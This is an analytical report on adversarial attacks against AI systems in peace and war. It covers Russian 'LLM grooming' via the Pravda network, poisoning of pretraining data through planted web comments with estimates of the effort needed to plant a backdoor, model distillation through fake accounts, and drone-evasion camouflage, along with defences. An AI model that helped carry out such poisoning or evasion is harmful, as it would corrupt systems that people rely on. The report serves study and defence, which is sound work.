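The Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages, is a case of data shaping that researchers have measured in detail. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a French government agency exposed the network in February 2024, and it published more than 3.6 million articles that year. The sites mostly copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, thought the network was aimed at chatbots more than at people. The project called this "LLM grooming", after large language models, but its view of the network's purpose is an inference.

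Such pages can affect a chatbot by entering its training data or by turning up when it searches the web to answer a question. Most studies measure only the chatbot's answers, which makes it hard to tell the two effects apart.

In March 2025, the company NewsGuard warned that AI assistants were giving answers that supported false or contested claims, based on an audit whose figures appear in infoDOCKET (2025). Several later studies also counted such answers: *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025); a study by the think tank Demos, reported in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026); *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (GDI, 2026); and *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026). ISD, a research organisation, looked for Russian state-attributed content in the answers, and *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and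 Fillies, 2026) counted the sources that AI assistants cited.

| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 10 chatbots, 15 false claims | 34% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 chatbots, 13 prompts, 416 answers | 5% supported the claim |
| ISD | 300 queries in five languages | 18% of answers contained Russian state-attributed content |
| Demos | 5 models, 3,000 answers | About one in six backed a sanctioned Russian outlet's claims |
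| GDI | 2 models, topics with little mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% repeated contested or false claims |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 4 assistants, 18,263 answers about Latvia's election | 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources, against 4.0% in Latvian |
| Greene and Shapiro | 5 models, 6,000 questions, nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

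Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim. Greene and Shapiro, who ran by far the largest test, say that earlier work overstated the problem because it used too few questions.

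Chatbots that rarely repeat false claims overall may still repeat them often on obscure subjects. Suppose 5 per cent of questions concern topics that only propaganda sites cover, and chatbots repeat false claims in 70 per cent of their answers to those questions and 3 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is then about 6 per cent. An intelligence analyst is more likely than an ordinary user to ask about such topics, for example whether a small bridge is open or what a remote warehouse contains.

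Alyukov and colleagues call these gaps in reliable coverage "data voids" and think they explain the results better than grooming does. In their test, 34 answers cited the Pravda network, almost all in response to narrow prompts that closely matched its stories, and only four used the links to support a false claim. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts. Their result is good evidence that the network had little broad influence in April 2025. But an adversary who wanted to mislead people about an obscure subject would write the kind of pages that fill a void, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create voids deliberately, so the result is weak evidence about what the network's owners intended.

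The Latvian study complicates both explanations. The Pravda network supplied only 1 per cent of the hostile-state citations, while openly Russian state media and institutions supplied most of them, usually on well-documented topics. The rate of these citations did not rise before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how assistants choose sources, especially in Russian, rather than a coordinated campaign. Most of the answers were factual, so such a citation does not mean the assistant repeated a lie.

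Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how often a comment planted on someone else's web page would end up in a training set. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comment sections, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the developers' filters. Multiplying these rates suggests that a planted comment would reach the training set on about 0.13 per cent of pages.

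Earlier experiments needed 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor. To get that many into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages chosen at random, or about 6,300 pages with comment sections (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)). Both figures are probably too low, because Graf and colleagues inserted the comments into saved copies of pages, where no moderator could delete them.

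The researchers also trained small models on text containing comments that favoured one company over a rival, and the models' output came to show the same preference. Later training to follow instructions reduced this effect to about 40 per cent of its original size in the smallest model and under 15 per cent in one with 709 million parameters. Commercial models are far larger, and none of these studies tested a military system.

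### Entering through a supplier

The best-known software supply-chain intrusion went through the American company SolarWinds and did not involve AI. In 2020, hackers inserted malicious code into updates of Orion, the company's network management program. About 18,000 customers received the updates. The hackers then broke further into the networks of a much smaller group, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation that December while investigating a theft of its own tools. The US government attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Russia denied involvement.

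AI developers depend on similar chains of trust. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to a public software library under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building models. For several days, people who installed PyTorch's test version could receive this package, which stole files from their computers. It did not alter models, but it ran on machines where people might have been training them.

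An adversary can also secretly own a supplier. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and rigged machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. The full story became public only in 2020. An intelligence service could similarly buy a labelling company and tell its staff to mislabel one type of launcher. This is speculation, and documented cases of states tampering with a military model's labels are much harder to find than cases of tampering with ordinary software.

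### Learning how a system works

An adversary can study some systems without gaining access to them. *JP 3-13.1* describes *electronic probing*, in which a force sends signals into an opponent's equipment to learn what the equipment can do. An aircraft that flies towards a coast and turns away may reveal which radars switch on and how quickly. An adversary could learn about an AI model in a similar way if an army responded every time the model raised an alarm. The adversary could vary a decoy's shape and see which versions bring out a patrol.

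Adversaries can steal detailed information about military systems in peacetime. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on military aircraft, including the C-17 transport. Adversaries can also learn from captured equipment. Iran obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, and Israel said that an Iranian drone it shot down in 2018 was a copy of the RQ-170. The outer shape is easier to copy than the software, so the resemblance does not show how much Iran learned about the original's computers.

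Outsiders can learn a great deal about a commercial AI model by asking it questions. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, created about 24,000 fake accounts to extract Claude's abilities. The technique, *distillation*, trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Adversaries can also practise attacks on the copy. Maven also used Claude, but this account of the extraction gives no sign that the companies had a military purpose, and questions to the public version would not reveal Maven's data or settings.

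### What Chinese military authors write

Chinese military writing treats war as a contest between opposing systems. Jeffrey Engstrom's 2018 study for RAND describes four kinds of target in these texts: the flow of information, essential functions such as command and reconnaissance, the structure that connects the parts, and the timing of operations. The aim is to stop the enemy's forces from working together, which may be easier than destroying them one by one. An AI-enabled targeting chain depends on all four, so the doctrine applies to it even where the texts do not mention AI.

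Claims about Chinese plans to attack AI itself need more care. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, says that China and Russia favour pre-emptive data poisoning, model theft and sabotage of algorithms, but it quotes no Chinese or Russian manual to support this. Wang and colleagues cite work on Chinese military and security writing that proposes using recommendation algorithms to influence foreign populations. This would target people's opinions and would not affect a military system such as a vehicle detector.

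Chinese researchers also worry about their own military's AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 study. The articles described a shortage of useful military data, weak networks and sensors, vulnerability to cyber attack, and systems that commanders might not trust. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its developers have little combat data of their own. The close resemblance between these concerns and American ones suggests that they are sincere, although researchers everywhere have a reason to stress problems they want money to solve.

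### The Australian proposal

The essay in The Forge argues that Australia cannot match the AI spending of China or the United States and should concentrate on making an opponent's AI unreliable. It is one author's proposal, not government policy, and it includes two ideas the author thinks Australia could use immediately.

One proposed method is the "data desert", in which Australian forces would deny data to an opponent by keeping radio silence, jamming sensors, sending false signals, and removing military doctrine and other traces from the internet. A second, "inverse logic", would confuse the opponent's models with unexpected behaviour, such as false fleet movements, decoys they cannot classify, and drones that imitate flocks of birds. The aim is to cause "analysis paralysis" in the opponent's software, so that the opponent would have to rely on people again.

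The data desert has the stronger basis, since it extends the logic of reserve modes. It works best for new equipment and habits, because deleting a document does not remove the copies an opponent has already made. Silence also makes it harder for Australian units to train together, and a sudden silence might warn an opponent that something is about to happen.

The mechanism behind inverse logic is doubtful. A typical image classifier does the same amount of calculation for a strange picture as for an ordinary one, and often gives a wrong answer for the strange one with high confidence. Strange inputs are more likely to overload the staff who check the alarms, or to produce mistakes that nobody notices. The essay acknowledges the more serious danger that a confused system might respond aggressively and escalate a crisis. It also warns that both methods could damage allies' trust, and calls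 for clear limits and a review after each use. It reports no trial of either method.

### Detection, attribution and defence

Withholding data is the hardest of these methods to detect, because the adversary does nothing observable. False data and tampered labels leave traces that look like ordinary mistakes. A planted weakness may have no effect until the war the adversary prepared it for.

Discovery can depend on luck. In March 2024, a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that some logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool used in many versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning trust on the project before adding the backdoor. Many people suspect a state was behind it, but nobody has publicly proved who he was. A login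 delay is easy to measure, but a model that misses one type of launcher may show no sign of the fault until someone tests it on that launcher.

Defenders can keep provenance records, which show where each file or image came from and who changed it. If a supplier is compromised, they can use these records to find everything it supplied or changed. The records do not prove that a supplier is honest or uncompromised. SolarWinds' malicious updates, for example, carried the company's genuine digital signature.

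Another defence is to exclude known bad sources. The developers of the TildeOpen language model removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from their training data, and GDI suggests a regularly updated exclusion list. Exclusion takes little effort, but it fails when false stories move to respectable-looking sites. Lawfare describes Russian narratives that passed through so many outlets that they eventually appeared in search results. Military intelligence also needs to read hostile state media, so labelling such sources in its software would be better than removing them.

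Armies can also keep test data secret from their own suppliers. If a separate team collects the test images, a labelling company cannot arrange for its errors to match those in the test. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* recommends outside audits, mock attacks and incentives for staff to report problems. Testers could use an automated method like Greene and Shapiro's to repeat one kind of audit each time a model or the propaganda changes. Audits are weakest against reserve modes, because the testers have no recording of the missing signal either.

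The public record could understate or overstate how common these attacks are. Victims keep intrusions secret, and successful attackers have no reason to reveal a weakness they may want to use again. But Alyukov and colleagues cite research showing that Kremlin propagandists exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and companies that sell protection also benefit when people fear attacks.

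Suppose defenders discover 5 per cent of successful attacks on military models and publish half of those. Each successful attack then has a 2.5 per cent chance of becoming public. If 40 attacks had succeeded, there would be about a 36 per cent chance (0.975⁴⁰) that none had become public. A lack of public reports therefore would not show that no attacks had succeeded.

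## How adversaries exploit weak points in war

Attacks are easier to see in war than in peacetime, because trucks burn, shells miss and both sides post videos. The reported figures are less trustworthy, because almost every success rate from Ukraine comes from an army that wants to keep its supporters' confidence or a company selling equipment, and neither has much reason to publish failures. Outsiders can check some claims by counting craters or matching footage to a location. Most known attacks targeted things AI depends on, such as a clear view, a radio link or a satellite signal, rather than the AI itself.

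### Camouflage and decoys

In 2026 Ukraine began sending AI-assisted drones against Russian supply trucks up to 250 kilometres behind the front. Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, interviewed an officer of the Azov corps, which says it developed the tactic. The officer said that the software can recognise a type of vehicle and attack it on its own, but that the corps leaves the decision to an operator.

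Ukraine's Hornet drones entered combat in January or February. Khomenko's *Ukraine's "Hornet" Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* describes footage, which appeared online on 13 April, of one hitting a truck. By the end of May, about four months after the drones' first use and seven weeks after the footage appeared, some Russian trucks had zebra stripes. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) quotes a Russian military blogger who called the paint an attempt to confuse the drones' guidance.

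The stripes on Russian trucks are meant to produce distribution shift. A model trained on pictures of plain green trucks has no examples of striped ones. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas, says that retraining would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern. A second, swirling design was already in use by 1 June. If the Russians repainted every four weeks, and the Ukrainians needed three weeks to photograph the new pattern, retrain the model and update their drones, the model would be out of date three quarters of the time. Cutting the work to one week would reduce that to a quarter.

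A model that recognised trucks of any colour would avoid this race, but it could also flag civilian vehicles, which share the roads with the trucks under attack. Geert De Cubber, a Belgian specialist in autonomous systems, told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not learn to flag school buses.

The paint has obvious limits. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, notes that the pattern may not work against infrared cameras, and developers could train drones to detect it, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. People can also spot a striped truck easily, but an operator controlling several drones may look only at vehicles the software has flagged.

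Nobody has published loss rates for striped and plain Russian trucks. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment and says the paint will not prevent any strikes. He would be unlikely to admit publicly that it worked. Outside analysts, who according to NDTV had located about 150 strikes on Russian vehicles since early May, might be able to compare the loss rates. If 20 per cent of the trucks on a road had stripes but only 10 per cent of those destroyed there did, a striped truck would be less than half as likely to be destroyed as a plain one ((10 ÷ 20) ÷ (90 ÷ 80) = 0.44). The analysts would also need pictures of ordinary traffic to estimate how many trucks have stripes, and would have to allow for Ukraine's choice of which strikes to show.

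Ordinary concealment may hinder the software more than stripes do. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage. His company builds semi-autonomous drones, so he had no commercial reason to understate the figure, but he gave no sample or definition. He thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open.

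From 2023, Russia also laid old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many vision models have difficulty recognising a plane covered this way. She did not describe a case in which the tyres made a Ukrainian missile miss.

Adversaries use camouflage to hide real targets from a detector and decoys to make it report false ones. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, from December 2026, describes dummy weapons left in plain view near real ones that are much better hidden. A searcher who finds the dummy may stop looking. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports the same approach with mannequins in trenches.

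These tricks also work on people. War on the Rocks describes Ukrainian mannequins that drew Russian tank fire near Kharkiv in the first weeks of the invasion. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, when people picked targets without help from a trained model, Yugoslav troops hid their vehicles and set out dummy tanks and guns. NATO counted 93 tanks hit, but Newsweek reported in 2000 that American investigators on the ground had found only 14 destroyed. NATO stood by its count, and the Yugoslav army may have towed some wrecks away.

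### Jamming, spoofing and better antennas

Satellite navigation is easy to disrupt because its signal is faint. *Jamming* drowns the signal in noise. A GPS satellite orbits about 20,000 kilometres up, so a jammer 20 kilometres from the receiver is 1,000 times closer, and each watt it transmits arrives roughly a million times stronger (1,000²). *Spoofing* replaces the signal with a false one. A receiver works out its distance from a satellite by timing the signal, so a time stamp wrong by a millionth of a second changes the measured distance by 300 metres.

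The best-known example is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Accounts agree that Russian jamming ruined its accuracy but differ on how quickly. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, who told Congress that the hit rate fell from 70 to 6 per cent in six weeks. He added that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. The Kyiv Post cites New York Times figures on nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023, which begin with a hit rate of 55 per cent in January 2023. Defence Blog's *US made weapons in Ukraine struggle against Russian jamming*, citing the Washington Post, puts the rate below 10 per cent by the time Ukraine stopped using the shells in 2023. The decline may have taken weeks on one front and months on another.

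Excalibur contains no AI, but drones often use the same satellite signals to find their position. If the invented army's drone receives a false position, its model can label a tank correctly while the map shows the tank in the wrong village.

Russia had the same problem with Ukrainian jamming and responded with multi-element antennas. These can compare the signals reaching each element and cancel those from a jammer's direction. As a rule of thumb, *n* elements can cancel at most *n* − 1 jammers. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) lists the versions of the Kometa antenna that Russia has developed.

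| Elements | When reported | Most jammers it could cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Before March 2024 | 3 |
| 8 | March 2024 | 7 |
| 12 | April 2025 | 11 |
| 16 | In mass production by late 2026, according to Ukrainian intelligence | 15 |

Journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty looked for the effect in satellite images. If bombs fell at random, fields would receive craters in proportion to their area, so extra craters outside the fields suggest better aim. Near Selydove in June 2025, Texty counted 704 craters, of which 285 were outside fields, 1.3 times the number expected by chance (about 218). Near Huliaipole between May and July 2026, this ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5.

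This evidence is better than most because the journalists counted the craters themselves instead of relying on either army's figures. However, the two areas are not strictly comparable. Near Selydove, the ratio could not have exceeded 3.2 (704 ÷ 218) even if every bomb had landed outside a field. Fields must therefore have covered more of the ground near Huliaipole, so the same aim would have produced a higher ratio there. Texty also does not know the intended targets. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July, which the journalists think may mean that Ukrainian jamming was becoming more effective.

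### Guidance on board the drone

Jamming can also cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Some drones avoid this by replacing the radio with a long optical fibre that unwinds behind them. Ukrainian officials cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* said in 2025 that Russia was using such drones to control the roads to several towns.

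AI guidance is another answer. The pilot flies the drone until its camera can see the target, then marks the target, and onboard software follows it for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. If the link fails during that time, the drone keeps going. The best published figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

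The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Ukrainian forces counted an attack as successful if the drone came within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may not be close enough to destroy a tank. According to Breaking Defense (2025), only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance. If commanders gave these scarce drones to their best crews, some of the improvement came from the crews' skill.

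Matviyuk's "less than half" refers to finding targets and the CSIS figures to reaching them, so the two are compatible. A drone that had to do both would succeed less often. If it found half of the targets and hit 75 per cent of those, it would hit about 38 per cent of all targets.

No success rate of similar quality has appeared for 2026. RSIS (2026) judges that AI guidance makes Ukraine's mid-range drones much harder to jam. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) found that pilots still flew drones by hand until the final stretch. The Azov officer estimated that jamming made up only about 10 per cent of Russia's effort against drones. The rest included nets, interceptor drones and men with shotguns every 50 metres along important roads. His estimate could mean that jamming never mattered much to his corps, or that the Russians now rely on it less because AI guidance and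 new radio links have made it less effective.

A drone with onboard guidance no longer needs a radio link for its final approach, but it depends more heavily on its camera and model, which the zebra stripes target. Planning software adds another weak point because it relies on reference data about enemy positions. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that AI chooses routes around known Russian jammers and air defences. The data become wrong as soon as a jammer moves.

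Both sides adapt too fast for any of this to last. The Azov officer said everything can change in three months, and a frequency open today may be jammed in a month. He thinks every unit needs its own laboratory to modify its drones. These laboratories speed up repairs, but they also mean that two drones of the same model may behave differently, so testing one is less useful for predicting how the other will behave.

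### Satellite links and data centres

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops prepared to invade Ukraine, modems across Europe lost contact with KA-SAT, a satellite that the American company Viasat uses to provide internet service. Viasat's customers included Ukraine's armed forces. A 2022 article from the Modern War Institute suggested that the attackers had sent out a corrupted update. Viasat instead reported that intruders had entered the network that managed the modems and sent the modems commands that overwrote part of their memory. The satellite kept working. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia.

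The attack hit communications and involved no AI. Its military effect is disputed. According to the article, which cited an official named Viktor Zhora, the hack wiped out the Ukrainian military's ability to communicate. Zhora had reportedly called it "a really huge loss", but he later said that people had misunderstood him, since the army mainly used landlines and kept the satellite service as a backup. His correction suggests that the attack was less crippling than the article concluded, and it supports having a second communications link.

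Ukraine found a replacement within days, when SpaceX activated its Starlink satellite service there, but this created a new dependence. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported in October that restrictions on American satellite services had exposed how much Ukraine relied on them. An enemy would have to destroy a great many of Starlink's thousands of satellites to disable the network, but SpaceX or the US government could decide to cut off Ukrainian users.

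An enemy could also weaken AI by damaging hardware such as data centres, cables and satellites, according to *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026). Reports in 2026 described Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf. It is not publicly known whether those centres ran any military AI, so the reports are weak evidence that such strikes can disable a targeting system.

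The likely effect of an attack on a data centre depends on where the software runs. A drone that carries its own model can finish an attack after the data centre burns down, but a fusion platform that gathers reports from a whole region may stop working. Cloud companies usually keep copies of customers' data in several buildings, which protects against a fire in one but less well against missiles aimed at all of them. Recovery can be quick if a current copy exists in another country, but secrecy rules may forbid an army from keeping one there.

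### Saturation

An enemy can also overwhelm a chain in which every part works. CSIS (2025) found that Russia increased its launches of Shahed attack drones from about 200 a week in September 2024 to more than 1,000 a week by March 2025. Many drones in a raid carry no explosives. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that decoys made up half the drones in Russian swarms. The decoys are made of foam or wood and carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly back to its source, so a small decoy looks like a Shahed on radar.

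A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western anti-aircraft missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Defenders can save missiles by identifying each aircraft before firing, but a large raid does not leave enough time to do so.

Suppose 100 drones arrive each night, half of them armed, and the defenders have 120 interceptors that never miss. If the crews identify each drone before firing, they have time to check only 40. They shoot down the 20 armed ones among them, and the other 30 armed drones get through. If the crews let software fire at everything, nothing gets through on the first night, but only 20 interceptors remain. On the second night those 20 stop about 10 armed drones and 40 get through. On the third night all 50 armed drones get through.

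| Armed drones through, in total | Crews identify first | Software fires at everything |
|---|---|---|
| After one night | 30 | 0 |
| After two nights | 60 | 40 |
| After three nights | 90 | 90 |
| After four nights | 120 | 140 |

Automation is the better choice for a short attack, but not for a long campaign unless the defenders can replace their interceptors cheaply. Ukraine has done this with interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs $2,500 according to Maurin, less than the decoy it destroys. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia added jet-powered drones to its attacks while Ukraine developed interceptors. By October 2026, according to Euronews, some Ukrainian units reported shooting down about 80 per cent of the jet-powered drones they faced, though units with worse results had less reason to report them.

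This adaptation took longer than repainting a truck because it required new aircraft and trained crews. Its purpose was to use up the defenders' time and ammunition. AI becomes involved when commanders give it decisions that people no longer have time to make. Ukraine does not publish how often its crews do this, so the push towards automation is inferred from the numbers. This risk appeared in 2003, when Patriot crews who had been trained to trust software built for mass missile attacks shot down two friendly aircraft.

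### The search for an attack on a model

No army, government or independent investigator is publicly known to have confirmed a machine-learning attack in combat, meaning one that uses a patch calculated to mislead a model, poisoned training data, a backdoor or instructions planted for a language model. Everything described so far in Ukraine, with the possible exception of the paint, can be understood without any knowledge of machine learning.

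The closest example is the zebra stripes, which count as an evasion attack because they are meant to make a model misclassify a truck. Researchers design printed patches by calculating the pattern against a copy of the target software, but nothing suggests that anyone did this with the Ukrainian software. No one has confirmed a case in which the stripes saved a truck.

Maurin has deceived soldiers in war but has not shown that the same method works on software. In January 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, he made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench whose status the Ukrainians did not know. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, with an unarmed third person who was apparently a prisoner. This revealed that the Russians held the position and were listening to Ukrainian radio. Maurin proposes deceiving automated classifiers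 in the same way, but calls this "my proposal, not an observed result". The admission is more credible because he founded a company that makes decoys.

Maurin also expects any advantage to be brief. A false signature may work the first time a classifier processes it, but a system retrained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake. Even a decoy that the software rejects uses some of the software's capacity or an analyst's time.

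China is preparing to deceive its opponents' military AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese troops learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed poisoned data to an opponent. This is evidence of training and intent, but China has not used these methods in a war.

Confirmed cases may be lacking because armies prefer cheaper tricks, as RAND's study of printed patches suggested, or because attacks have happened and nobody recognised them. Kunertova warns that as AI-enabled systems grow more complex, foreign interference becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary failure. A drone that flies past a truck leaves no record of whether mud, shadow or a calculated pattern hid the truck. The preference for cheaper tricks probably explains more of the Ukrainian record, because both sides change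 equipment so often that a carefully designed attack could be obsolete before it was ready.

### Single points of failure and strength in numbers

The Modern War Institute article uses the Viasat attack to argue against the Pentagon's plan to link every sensor to every weapon. Each new connection gives an attacker another way in, and a single shared system lets one break-in affect everyone. Separate networks would force the attacker to break into each one. In *Emerging Warfare Dynamics in the Algorithmic Age*, Compton (2026) similarly expects attackers to shift their targets from tanks and aircraft to critical nodes.

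Others see large numbers of linked machines as a source of strength. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* summarises a RAND report which argues that AI could let an army field a bigger force of expendable robots at a lower total cost. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), QOSHE's copy of an article by the retired general David Petraeus and Flanagan, argues that jamming will push armies towards groups of machines that share information and coordinate without people. If the enemy destroys a few, the others can take over their tasks.

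The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of failure. Having many units protects a force against losses that happen one at a time, but not against common-cause failures, such as the loss of a shared network. The modems of Viasat's customers were spread across thousands of places and would have been very hard to bomb, but the attackers disabled them through one management network.

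Suppose a mission needs 50 of 100 drones to arrive, and each drone independently has a 30 per cent chance of being lost. On average, 70 will arrive, and the number will almost never fall below 50. But if all the drones depend on one satellite service that is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, the mission will fail at least 5 per cent of the time, even with 1,000 drones.

A second link with an independent 10 per cent failure rate would cut that figure to 0.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.1), provided crews can always switch to it. If they have never practised the switch and manage it only 70 per cent of the time, the figure would be about 1.9 per cent (0.05 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7)). This supports Kunertova's advice that NATO should keep backup communication systems and rehearse their use.

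Cheap linked drones have therefore made Ukraine's forces harder to defeat in one respect, since Russia must now defend hundreds of kilometres of road against them. Ukraine's forces could still be vulnerable to the loss of a shared service, depending on what else their drones can use. The Azov officer said his corps does not rely on Starlink alone, but he would not name the alternatives because the Russians had not yet captured any. Armies keep wartime reserve modes secret for the same reason, and this secrecy protects them until the enemy recovers a drone with the equipment intact.
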